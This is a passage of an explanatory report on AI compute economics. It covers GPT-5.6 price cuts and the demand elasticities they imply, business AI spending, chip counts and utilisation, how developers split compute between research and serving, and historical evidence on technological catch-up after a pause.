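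### OpenAI's price cuts in July 2026

OpenAI described one efficiency gain in enough detail to trace what happened to it. Its GPT-5.6 family has three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, in the middle; and Luna, the cheapest. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that Sol, under human direction, had rewritten and tuned much of the code that serves the models, which helped cut serving costs by 20 percent. Sol also designed and ran hundreds of experiments that made token generation over 15 percent more efficient.

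OpenAI's engineers, quoted in Willison (2026), said that even when each operation was fast, chips could sit idle while data moved through memory or other work finished. Sol found calculations that the software could do in advance, skip or run in parallel, and helped spread requests more evenly across machines.

The next day, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. It cut Terra's price by 20 percent and left Sol's unchanged. It also introduced a fast mode for Sol, which generates text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

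Luna's price cut was much bigger than the two announced gains. A 20 percent fall in cost lets the same money buy 1.25 times as much service. If the 15 percent gain is additional, the same money buys 1.25 × 1.15 ≈ 1.44 times as much. Luna's customers got five times as many tokens for their money. On a logarithmic scale, the two gains account for at most 23 percent of the price cut, and less if the 20 percent already includes the 15 percent.

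The rest of the price cut must have come from other savings, a lower margin or both. OpenAI credits years of improvements in how it builds and serves its models, so Luna may already have been much cheaper to run than its old price suggested. If the two announced gains were the only savings and Luna's new price covers its serving costs, then serving Luna before those gains cost at most 29 percent of the old price, for a margin of at least 71 percent. OpenAI could also be selling Luna at a loss to win customers.

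OpenAI had a reason to cut prices. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), customers had become much more interested in price, and cheap Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that Luna now cost less than some of those models.

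Terra's 20 percent price cut matches the announced fall in serving costs. Sol's customers got no price cut, though they could now pay for faster answers. Answering faster usually requires processing fewer requests together, so fast mode probably uses more compute per token. OpenAI could keep whatever it saved on standard Sol requests as profit, or use the freed machines for other customers or research. It didn't say how much went to each.

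OpenAI also kept its subscription fees and usage limits the same but counted Luna and Terra use against those limits at the new, lower rates. A subscriber who spent the whole allowance on Luna could therefore use it about five times as much for the same fee. That subscriber benefits only by using more, and has no financial reason to leave any of the allowance unused.

### What happened during a 19-day discount

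OpenRouter offered a further 50 percent discount on Luna and Terra from July 27 to August 14. OpenAI's own price cuts took effect on July 30. With both reductions, Luna cost 90 percent less than its original price and Terra 60 percent less. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily token use during the discount with that of the weeks before it. The last two rows below are calculations from its figures.

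| | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of original price, July 27–29 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Share of original price, July 30–August 14 | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| Daily tokens, as a multiple of the earlier level | 13.8 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| Implied elasticity | 1.1 to 1.3 | 1.9 to 2.0 | – |
| Customer spending, as a multiple of the earlier level | 1.4 to 2.3 | 2.2 to 2.3 | 1.1 |

The implied elasticity is the logarithm of the factor by which tokens rose, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the price fell. For Luna at its lowest price, this is ln 13.8 / ln 10 ≈ 1.14. The higher elasticities account for the first three days, when the discount was smaller. The spending ranges depend on how many tokens customers bought in those three days. The calculation assumes that the mix of input, output and cached text stayed the same.

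Both unadjusted elasticities are above 1, and customers spent more on each model after its price fell. But use would probably have grown without a discount, because OpenAI released the models on July 9 and the earlier period covers only their first 18 days, when many customers hadn't yet tried them. Use of Sol, which came out the same day, grew only 1.1-fold, and adjusting for that growth lowers the elasticities by about 0.05 for Luna and 0.1 for Terra. This adjustment may be too small, since developers may adopt a flagship immediately but take longer to build a cheap model into their products.

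Use after the OpenRouter discount ended also suggests that price was only part of the cause. The prices of Luna and Terra doubled, but their combined daily token use averaged 38 percent more than during the discount. OpenRouter attributed this mainly to "a few whales" (very large customers). Of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the models during the discount, 32 percent were still using them in the six days after it, and 18 percent used them at least as much as before. The discount may have worked partly as advertising, in which case a permanent price cut would produce a weaker response.

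Price clearly mattered too. On August 17, Sol got its own 50 percent discount, and its use jumped at once.

### Why the discount doesn't give a market elasticity

Luna and Terra's combined share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent. Other developers' models lost 5.3 percentage points of share and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so OpenRouter concludes that about three quarters of the gain came from OpenAI's competitors. A customer who moves a job from a rival's model to Luna increases Luna's token count but not necessarily the market's. If the rival had cut its price by the same amount, the customer would have had no reason to move. The elasticity of one model among hundreds is therefore weak evidence of what happens when all models get cheaper.

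The change in shares also doesn't show how many customers switched. Suppose customers bought 1,000 tokens, including 7 from Luna and Terra. If they moved 71 tokens' worth of work to these two models from others, the two models' combined share would rise to 7.8 percent and total use would stay the same. Their share would also rise to 7.8 percent if customers bought 77 additional tokens from them and changed nothing else. In that case, rivals' share would fall by 6.6 points even though customers bought as many tokens from them as before.

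OpenRouter reports that rivals' token use rose slightly during the discount, so its share figures are compatible with any effect on total use from zero to about 8 percent. OpenAI's other models lost more than a quarter of their share, while rivals lost only about 6 percent of theirs. This suggests that OpenAI's existing customers were much more likely to switch than other developers' customers.

Switching can also reduce compute use. If a customer moves a job from a large model to Luna and the token count stays the same, the job probably needs fewer chip-hours. Luna's token count could then rise while the compute used to serve that customer falls.

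OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. *AI Premium*, by Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, estimates that it handles about 2 percent of the world's monthly token use. Its customers can switch models easily, which is one of the main reasons to use it.

### Total use and total spending

Total token use has grown very quickly. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026, Google's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for outside developers and businesses. That is roughly 1.4 quadrillion a month, and twice the rate of two quarters earlier.

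Spending has risen too. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, tracks its customers' purchases of AI. Its *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) found that average monthly spending on tokens had grown 13-fold since January 2025. American firms surveyed by the Atlanta Fed (2026) expected to spend $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025. The 2026 figure would come to roughly $280 billion across private companies.

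In June, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, while token prices had fallen more than 90 percent since 2023. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, called this "Jevons paradox in action".

The doubling came from an index by the data company Silicon Data. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) describes the index as the average price per million tokens, weighted by how much customers use each model. It doesn't measure total spending or how many tokens customers bought. If the index doubled, customers were paying twice as much for the average token, probably because they had moved to more expensive models, which would continue the upgrading of 2025. The index peaked at $2.07 in late May and had dropped below $1 by October, roughly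 its level in late 2025.

Rogelberg also cites better evidence for Slok's view, from an analysis by the consulting firm Bain. The cost per token halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while token use grew by 450 percent, which implies that spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level. Bain's analysts attribute the extra use to companies upgrading their models, agents using more tokens per query, and staff giving AI larger jobs.

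### Business spending in late 2026

Ramp's data gave less support to the Jevons view in the second half of 2026. The data cover more than 70,000 businesses and include subscriptions, coding agents, tokens and rented chips, according to TechInformed. The first sign was weak demand for Fable 5, then Anthropic's best and most expensive model. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that in its first month, Fable 5 accounted for only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. OpenAI's Sol, which cost about half as much, made up 25 percent of OpenAI's tokens.

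In September, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported three further changes:

- The average price that businesses paid per million tokens had fallen 41 percent since March, from $1.15 to $0.68.
- The most capable models' share of tokens had dropped from a peak of 53 percent in August to 45 percent.
- Median monthly spending in the top 1 percent of firms fell 9.7 percent in August, from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee.

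The last change matters most for total demand because, as Roytburg notes, the top 1 percent of firms provide about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. It is also the least certain, because many engineers take holidays in August and the group is small enough for late transactions to change the result. Ramp had just revised its July figure for these firms from about $7,400 to $8,000.

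Later data partly reversed this pattern. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), Ramp's November update, reports that the top 1 percent spent $10,200 per employee in October, up 9 percent in a month. Total AI spending rose only 1.65 percent from September, to a new peak. The average token price fell another 21 percent that month, so customers were using many more tokens for nearly the same money. Phillips reports that token spending had also been flat in August and September while use kept rising, which had not happened before in Ramp's data.

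Company budgets could explain this pattern. A firm with a fixed budget B buys B / p tokens at price p, so its elasticity is exactly 1 until it runs out of uses for them. Rogelberg reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then limited spending to $1,500 per employee per month. Other firms told Ramp they had made cheaper models the default for staff.

Before these limits, some of the growth in token use was probably overhead. Meta and Amazon encouraged employees to use as much AI as possible and ranked them by how many tokens they used. Both companies dropped the rankings in May, according to Roytburg. Nobody has published an estimate of how many tokens employees used only to climb the rankings.

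OpenAI says Luna performs about as well as the best models of a year earlier at roughly 6 percent of the cost per task, a 17-fold fall. That is faster than the 5- to 10-fold yearly fall that Gundlach and colleagues found, but it is OpenAI's own comparison and includes the large price cut. If the comparison is roughly right, a company that moved from Sol to Luna could have kept the previous year's quality and lowered its bill.

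Spending by department also shows signs of the slower response that daily price data do not capture. In October, customer service teams accounted for 13.3 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, up from 0.8 percent in June. Kharazian suggests they may be using AI for chatbots, for which cheap, fast models are well suited. Engineering still made up 72 percent, and its spending was below its summer peak.

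### Reading an elasticity from the totals

Calculating an elasticity from these totals, as for the discount, could be misleading, though two more sources give enough information to try. Vercel, which runs a gateway that connects developers to many AI models, found that token use doubled between May and July 2026 while spending rose 74 percent. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) makes a similar comparison between October and November but doesn't name the dataset, so it deserves less weight.

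| Data | Average price | Tokens | Spending | Apparent elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bain, in Rogelberg, December 2024 to December 2025 | 0.50 | 5.5 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| Vercel, May to July 2026 | 0.87 | 2.0 | 1.74 | 5.0 |
| Ramp, in Kharazian, September to October 2026 | 0.79 | 1.29 | 1.02 | 1.1 |
| EconoTimes, October to November 2026 | 0.61 | 1.79 | 1.08 | 1.2 |

All changes are multiples of the starting level. Bain's spending figure, Vercel's price and Ramp's token count are calculated from the other two columns. Ramp's row is approximate because its price and spending figures may not cover exactly the same weeks.

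These apparent elasticities range from 1.1 to 5.0, so they can't all describe how the same market responds to price. Token use was also growing for other reasons, such as better models and more companies trying agents. If those reasons alone would have raised token use fourfold in Bain's year, the halving of the price explains only the remaining factor of 5.5 / 4 ≈ 1.4, and the elasticity is about 0.5. If they would only have doubled token use, the elasticity is about 1.5. The data don't show which assumption is closer to the truth, so we can't tell from them whether cheaper tokens raised total spending.

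The average price also depends partly on what buyers choose. It falls when they choose a smaller model, even if no seller has changed a price. Chris Clark, a co-founder of OpenRouter, told Phillips that agents also lower it because so much of the text they process is cheap cached input. Setting up a long-running agent can therefore raise the token count and lower the average price at the same time, which looks like a strong response to a price cut.

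Spending is a better guide to compute than token counts, because tokens that are cached or come from a small model cost less to serve. If margins and the cost of computing stay the same, flat spending means customers use as much compute as before. More or better work has then absorbed the whole efficiency gain, which is a rebound of 100 percent. If providers cut their margins, as OpenAI may have done with Luna, the same spending buys more compute, and the rebound is above 100 percent.

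EconoTimes reports that monthly rents rose in November by 4.4 percent for Nvidia's A100 chip, 6.7 percent for the H100 and 10.9 percent for the newer B200. Demand for chips was therefore still outgrowing the supply available for rent, even though the average token had become much cheaper. The higher rents could come from training as well as from serving customers, so they are weak evidence about elasticity. But they are good evidence against a large surplus of idle chips in the rental market, because owners of idle chips would cut rents to attract customers.

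## Evidence on how AI companies use their computers

Rising rental prices for AI chips suggest that few are idle, but they don't show how many chips exist or what their owners do with them. For that, researchers rely on estimates of chip sales, what companies tell investors, and the financial accounts Anthropic published in October 2026 when it filed to go public.

### How many chips there are

Researchers often measure AI computing capacity in H100 equivalents. One H100 equivalent is the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. By Epoch AI's count, the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

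Fewer chips were running than had been sold, because buyers need time to install them. About 16 million units were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two, so 20 to 40 percent of all AI computing capacity ever sold was not yet running. Epoch AI assumed these delays rather than observing them. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks.

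These uninstalled chips are idle, but their owners can't switch them on at will. They are also a normal result of fast growth. If the stock of chips triples every year and installation lags by three months, 24 percent of the stock (1 − 3^(−1/4)) is uninstalled at any time.

The table gives estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column compares them with the 12 to 16 million units running.

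| Developer | Million H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 4–5% |

Together the five had about 6.1 million units, or 38 to 51 percent. Nobody has fully accounted for the rest, but Epoch AI thinks it probably includes compute used by smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems that choose posts and advertisements for social networks. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

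### Evidence that the chips are booked

The large sellers of AI computing all report shortages. Google's cloud revenue grew 82 percent in the year to mid-2026, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attributed partly to demand for AI infrastructure. The company said it was still supply constrained. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July that the company would not be able to meet all the demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027 either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described cloud GPUs as sold out.

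All three have an interest in making their products sound scarce, so prices are better evidence. The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, when newer chips were on the way. By May 2026, the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 percent that year, according to Epoch AI. Old chips normally get cheaper, so buyers must have been competing for them.

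Anthropic also paid extra to get compute quickly. When demand exceeds what it has already reserved, it buys short-term capacity, which costs more than capacity under long-term contracts. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts this short-term compute at $5.0 billion for a single quarter.

All this is good evidence that customers have booked nearly every working chip. But they can leave a booked chip idle, as some startups have done, or use it for a job that needs little of its computing power.

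### How hard a booked chip works

Engineers measure this with model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that does the model's own calculations. A FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. For training,

MFU = (6 × N × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak operations per second),

where N is the number of parameters in use. For serving, the 6 becomes a 2.

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on up to 16,000 H100s and reported using 38 to 43 percent of the chips' peak computing capacity, a measure called MFU. Chips lose the rest mainly while waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Even perfect software could therefore have sped up the same calculations by at most 2.6-fold, far less than the 330-fold speedup left in Schardl's fastest matrix program.

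DeepSeek has published enough figures to compare training and serving on one model and one kind of chip, Nvidia's H800. The main training stage of V3, with its 37 billion parameters in use per token, took 2.66 million chip-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. In early 2025, DeepSeek said that a server with eight H800s generated about 14,800 tokens a second on average. A server reading prompts handled 73,700, and about 56 percent of all input came from stored results. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

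| Work | Trillion operations a second per chip | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 343 | 35% |
| Reading prompts | about 300 | about 30% |
| Generating tokens | 137 | 14% |

The calculation leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, so the true shares are somewhat higher. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers. The chip's peak speed is twice as high for these, so every share would halve if measured against that peak.

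The memory bottleneck that reduced the number of copies in the earlier calculation also limited generation to about 40 percent of the speed of training. Reading a prompt largely avoids this bottleneck because the chip processes thousands of tokens at once.

The idle 86 percent during generation is hard to use for anything else, because adding a second model to the same chip would only make both wait longer for memory. To use it, the owner has to group more requests together, shrink the model, or redesign it so that the chip reads less data per token.

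MFU also counts every operation the model performs, including those spent on useless tokens. An agent that goes over the same plan ten times could have as high an MFU as one that goes over it once.

### How developers divide their compute

OpenAI spent a reported $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). For 2024, Epoch AI estimated that about $5 billion went to research and development and $2 billion to serving customers. Most of the research compute went to experiments, not to the final training runs of released models.

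| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 70% | about 30% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | more than half | less than a third |

Epoch AI worked out Anthropic's 2025 split from press reports of $4.1 billion for training models and a profit margin that implies $2.7 billion for inference. The 2026 row comes from Anthropic's filing, via Downing, and may classify costs differently.

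Older AI businesses used their computers quite differently. In 2022, Facebook's researchers reported that about 10 percent of the power for machine learning went to experiments, 20 percent to training and 70 percent to inference (reproduced in Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026, *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data*). Much of that inference was used to recommend posts to billions of people throughout the day.

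OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which became public through the press, are less informative. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with close to half of the costs paid to Microsoft. The payments to Microsoft roughly match the reported cloud bill, but they aren't divided between research and serving users.

Anthropic's filing shows more clearly where savings went. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue grew 14-fold over the same period. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that compute costs per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 in early 2025 to 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026.

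If less than a third of the $8.9 billion went to serving customers, serving cost under 18 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with about 60 cents in 2025. Cheaper serving probably explains part of the fall, and higher prices for Anthropic's products could explain the rest. Either way, the company spent more on research compute in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025, rather than keeping the difference as idle machines.

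The ratio then went back up. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that Anthropic spent 58 percent of its revenue on compute in the third quarter. Revenue was $16.8 billion, so compute cost about $9.7 billion, 74 percent more than in the second quarter. Some of the increase came from higher prices for short-term capacity, so the amount of compute probably grew less than the spending did.

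Outsiders can't take this analysis much further. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each cloud supplier or how much it earns through each.

### How much redirection could add

These splits limit how much a developer could gain by redirecting its own machines. If OpenAI had moved all its serving capacity to research at the end of 2025, its research compute would have doubled. OpenAI's total compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so a doubling equals about six months of ordinary growth. If Anthropic had moved a third of its compute to its other uses in early 2026, the compute for those uses would have increased by half.

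A company could make a single training run much larger, because final runs use only a small share of its compute. If a run normally took 10 percent (an invented figure), the company could make it ten times as large by stopping everything else, but it would then have no experiments to guide the run.

The compute a company can gain by buying other people's machines is also limited. If OpenAI had owned every AI chip running at the end of 2025, it would have had 7 to 9 times its actual compute, equal to about a year and a half of growth at its recent rate. In the earlier formula for a jump, J × H, the hardware factor H was therefore about 2 for research inside OpenAI and at most 9 for the whole world.

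### What would slow a move

The quickest way for an AI company to repurpose its computers is to switch them from serving customers to running AI systems that do research, because both are inference. The chips already hold the model and only have to be sent different requests. No developer has published how long this switch takes, but the hardware seems to allow it within hours. Switching the same machines to training is harder.

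**Memory.** A common training method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, including records of how the parameter has been changing. Serving the model takes two bytes or fewer per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 16 trillion bytes for training and up to 2 trillion for serving. If each chip holds 80 billion bytes, that is about 200 chips for training and up to 25 for serving. Small groups of machines don't have enough memory to train such a model this way, but large groups do.

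**Networks.** A company can spread its serving machines across many sites, because each request needs only the chips that hold one copy of the model. But in training, all the chips have to combine their results after each update. Suppose two sites train that trillion-parameter model together and exchange 2 trillion bytes per update over a link that carries a trillion bits a second. If the calculation takes 20 seconds and the exchange takes another 16, the chips spend 44 percent of their time waiting, unless engineers run the two at the same time or make the sites exchange results less often.

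This matters less for experiments, which use most of the research compute and usually fit within one site. Some sites are also very large. Epoch AI estimates that the Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, held the equivalent of 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025, or about 40 percent of Anthropic's total.

OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips, so it can move work between sites fairly easily. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and code tuned for one runs badly or not at all on another. Anthropic has built software that decides which work goes to which chips, which it says took "years of significant investment" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It has therefore already made much of the investment that switching requires, while a newcomer would still have to make it.

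Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude on their own cloud services, and Epoch AI warns that a developer may be unable to switch the machines used for such sales to research. It estimates that these machines made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. By 2026, sales through the three cloud services brought in 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue. If serving customers takes a third of Anthropic's compute, and that third is divided in proportion to revenue, these machines would now make up about 15 percent of the total.

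Suppliers can also redirect machines. Forlini notes that Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers, which are also its competitors, could put their own needs first. Either side can end Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, starting in 2027.

If Anthropic had stopped service for one quarter in the spring of 2026, it would have lost $11.6 billion in revenue. It could have survived that because it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to pay for over three years of compute at the third-quarter rate. Losing customers permanently would be a bigger problem. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time, while the company remains bound to its suppliers. Forlini puts its commitments to suppliers at $542 billion to $567 billion, and others put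 them at about $800 billion.

A company might accept the loss if it thought the research was worth more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. So far, though, Anthropic has met growing needs by buying more compute rather than turning customers away.

### Companies that have moved compute

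In early 2025, DeepSeek said that it ran its models for customers on all its serving machines during the busy daytime hours, then moved some of them to research and training each night. Its service used 278 servers at the peak and 227 on average, or about 2,200 and 1,800 chips. This is direct evidence that the same machines can switch between serving and training within hours, but DeepSeek's scale is hundreds of times smaller than OpenAI's.

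In a much larger transfer, xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. The site has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, nearly half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025 and a quarter of what Anthropic was using. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for this site and part of a second one. xAI was expanding the second site at the time, so it had somewhere else to run its own work.

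Google makes smaller adjustments to how it uses its compute all the time. About half of its machine-learning compute in 2026 goes to its cloud business, and an executive told investors that Alphabet weighs the expected return from search, cloud, self-driving cars and other uses before dividing up its compute. Meta may have moved a large share of its compute from recommending posts to frontier models after it reorganised its AI work in 2025, but Epoch AI infers this from the company's priorities and has no figures.

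OpenAI's closure of Sora is another case, but the amount of compute it moved is unknown. No leading developer took most of its machines away from customers in any of these cases. There is therefore strong evidence that companies can move part of their fleet, but the claim that they could suddenly move all of it is still an inference from how the machines work.

### Electricity as a long-run check

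Electricity use provides an independent check on what companies say about their machines, because the machines need power to run. Wiesner and colleagues' figures for 2010 to 2018 come from a 2020 study led by the energy researcher Eric Masanet. Data centres' electricity use barely rose over those years, and efficiency accounted for 97 percent of the growth in computation, measured on a logarithmic scale.

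Since then, data center electricity use has climbed. Rottenberg and colleagues cite International Energy Agency (IEA) figures showing that it grew 12 percent a year from 2017, more than doubling to about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found similar growth in the United States, from 58 terawatt-hours in 2014 to 176 in 2023.

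Most of OpenAI's recent growth in computing power came from using more electricity rather than from more efficient chips. OpenAI reports that its data centre capacity grew 9.5-fold, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew about 17-fold over the same period, so better chips gave about 1.8 times as much calculation per watt. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for 20 percent of the growth and greater power use for 80 percent. These shares are rough, because Epoch AI derived the computing power from the gigawatts and a likely mix of chips, and the 0.2 figure is heavily rounded.

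AI companies used their hardware gains and added more machines. If they had saved the gains, their power use would have stayed flat or fallen, but it rose. Whether they also used the gains from better algorithms can't be determined from power use, because better algorithms change what each operation achieves, not how much power it takes. Power use also doesn't show whether the answers produced were useful or wasted.

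It is also hard to say how much of the rise is due to AI. The acceleration began in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, when cloud computing, video and social media were all growing. Rottenberg and colleagues note that estimates of AI's share vary widely, partly because researchers define AI differently. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power by early 2026. Running at that level all year would take 88 terawatt-hours, about a fifth of what all data centres used in 2024. The IEA expects data centres to use around 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, mostly because of AI, which would mean growth of about 16 percent a year.

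## Historical evidence on catch-up after a pause

If governments stopped companies from developing more capable AI, existing computers would remain and engineers would probably keep designing better ones. If a worldwide ban ended completely after five years, developers could immediately train on far more compute than before, and AI might make up five years of progress in a few months. Opponents of a pause worry that researchers and governments would then have less time to adjust to each new level of ability than if progress had been steady.

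Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used similar reasoning in February 2023 to favour developing AI early. He wrote that human-level AI would be more likely to lead to a slow takeoff if it came soon, because there would be less of a compute overhang. A slow takeoff would give researchers more time to solve safety problems by experiment. He also thought developers could coordinate more easily if AI came soon.

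Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that took up much of the world's computing power might still discover better algorithms and chip designs, which would soon make room for a thousand faster AIs. They think efficiency could improve a lot, since a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. They also doubt that a rapid series of smarter models would teach anyone to build safe ones, because nobody is close to knowing how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want.

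Yudkowsky and Soares add that Altman's rush to build much more hardware showed the argument was a hollow excuse. OpenAI's data centre capacity did grow 9.5-fold in the two years after 2023, which is hard to reconcile with wanting little spare compute. That is evidence about Altman's motives, but it doesn't show whether the argument is right. If existing models already use the extra hardware well, it also leaves little untapped capability for a later algorithm to exploit.

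### A search through other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs for steady growth, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. Most of the graphs came from a database of costs and production with 135 entries and from 21 case studies of technological records. He counted a case as overhang only if the pause had an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and the catch-up came from inputs that had improved during the pause.

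The land speed record came closest to showing catch-up after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Record speeds then rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend, and another pause followed.

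Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. The rapid progress therefore came 18 years after the war ended, once record-seekers could get the better engines. This suggests that an improved input can cause a jump, but not that the jump comes as soon as the original obstacle disappears. Heninger also notes that record-breaking cars cost at most tens of millions of dollars. In a more important field, someone might have tried a jet engine sooner.

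The graph that looked most like overhang showed the capacity of optical cables, but the pause in that graph had a technical cause. Moving to the fourth generation of cables required three changes at once, while most earlier moves had required one. This case fits the argument that AI will jump when a missing insight arrives better than the argument that it will catch up after a pause.

Heninger also considered the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industry improved during those years and other countries kept producing alcohol, so American producers might have been able to make it much more cheaply afterwards. He found no comparable price data, but Americans drank less after the ban than before, which doesn't suggest a sharp fall in cost.

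He concluded that overhang is uncommon and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause. He still considers a hardware overhang plausible enough to worry about.

### What readers made of the examples

Some readers thought Heninger's examples, including nuclear power, did show overhang. The cost of American reactors fell in the 1960s and then rose steeply as safety rules tightened. Heninger points out that supporters of nuclear power expect looser rules to cut costs perhaps tenfold, whereas extending the 1960s trend to the present would imply a millionfold cut. He takes this as a sign that even enthusiasts don't expect full catch-up.

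One reader replied that engineers had designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone had built. The cost of materials rules out a millionfold cut in any case. The reader expected growth to be slow while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, then faster. Progress could therefore speed up after a pause without returning to the old trend, and Heninger's search pattern would miss some of these cases.

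Another reader suggested the Washington Naval Treaty, which restricted warships between the world wars. Heninger found data on total tonnage that seemed to show overhang for the American navy and possibly the Italian one, but not for other great powers. A naval history blogger then convinced him that the data were too unreliable to use. In response, a commenter counted only aircraft carriers, treating each escort carrier as 30 percent of a full-sized one, and found that the American fleet grew about eightfold during the Second World War. The blogger answered that the war caused this growth and that, without the war, the navy would not have had over 30 full-sized carriers in 1945.

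The bigger weakness is that Heninger doesn't report how many of his graphs contained a relevant pause. A graph of a technology that nobody interrupted can't show whether progress catches up after an interruption. If none of n comparable pauses led to full catch-up, the true rate could still, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

That is 63 percent for three pauses, 26 percent for ten and 6 percent for fifty. He says that many graphs show pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but not how many of those pauses had outside causes. A better test would list pauses imposed from outside before looking at what followed, then measure growth after each. The list might be short, because governments rarely stop a technology completely and then let it resume without restrictions.

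The search is good evidence that the feared leap has no clear historical precedent, but weak evidence about how likely such a leap would be after an AI pause.

### Would the inputs keep improving?

Heninger suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Bans meant to be temporary tend to last, and when they end, some restrictions usually remain. In 1974, for example, American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed after a conference in 1975, but under strict guidelines. A ban also discourages investors and students from entering a field, and it reduces demand for the technology's inputs. Jet-powered cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, but AI is a major market for graphics chips, so an AI pause could slow chip development.

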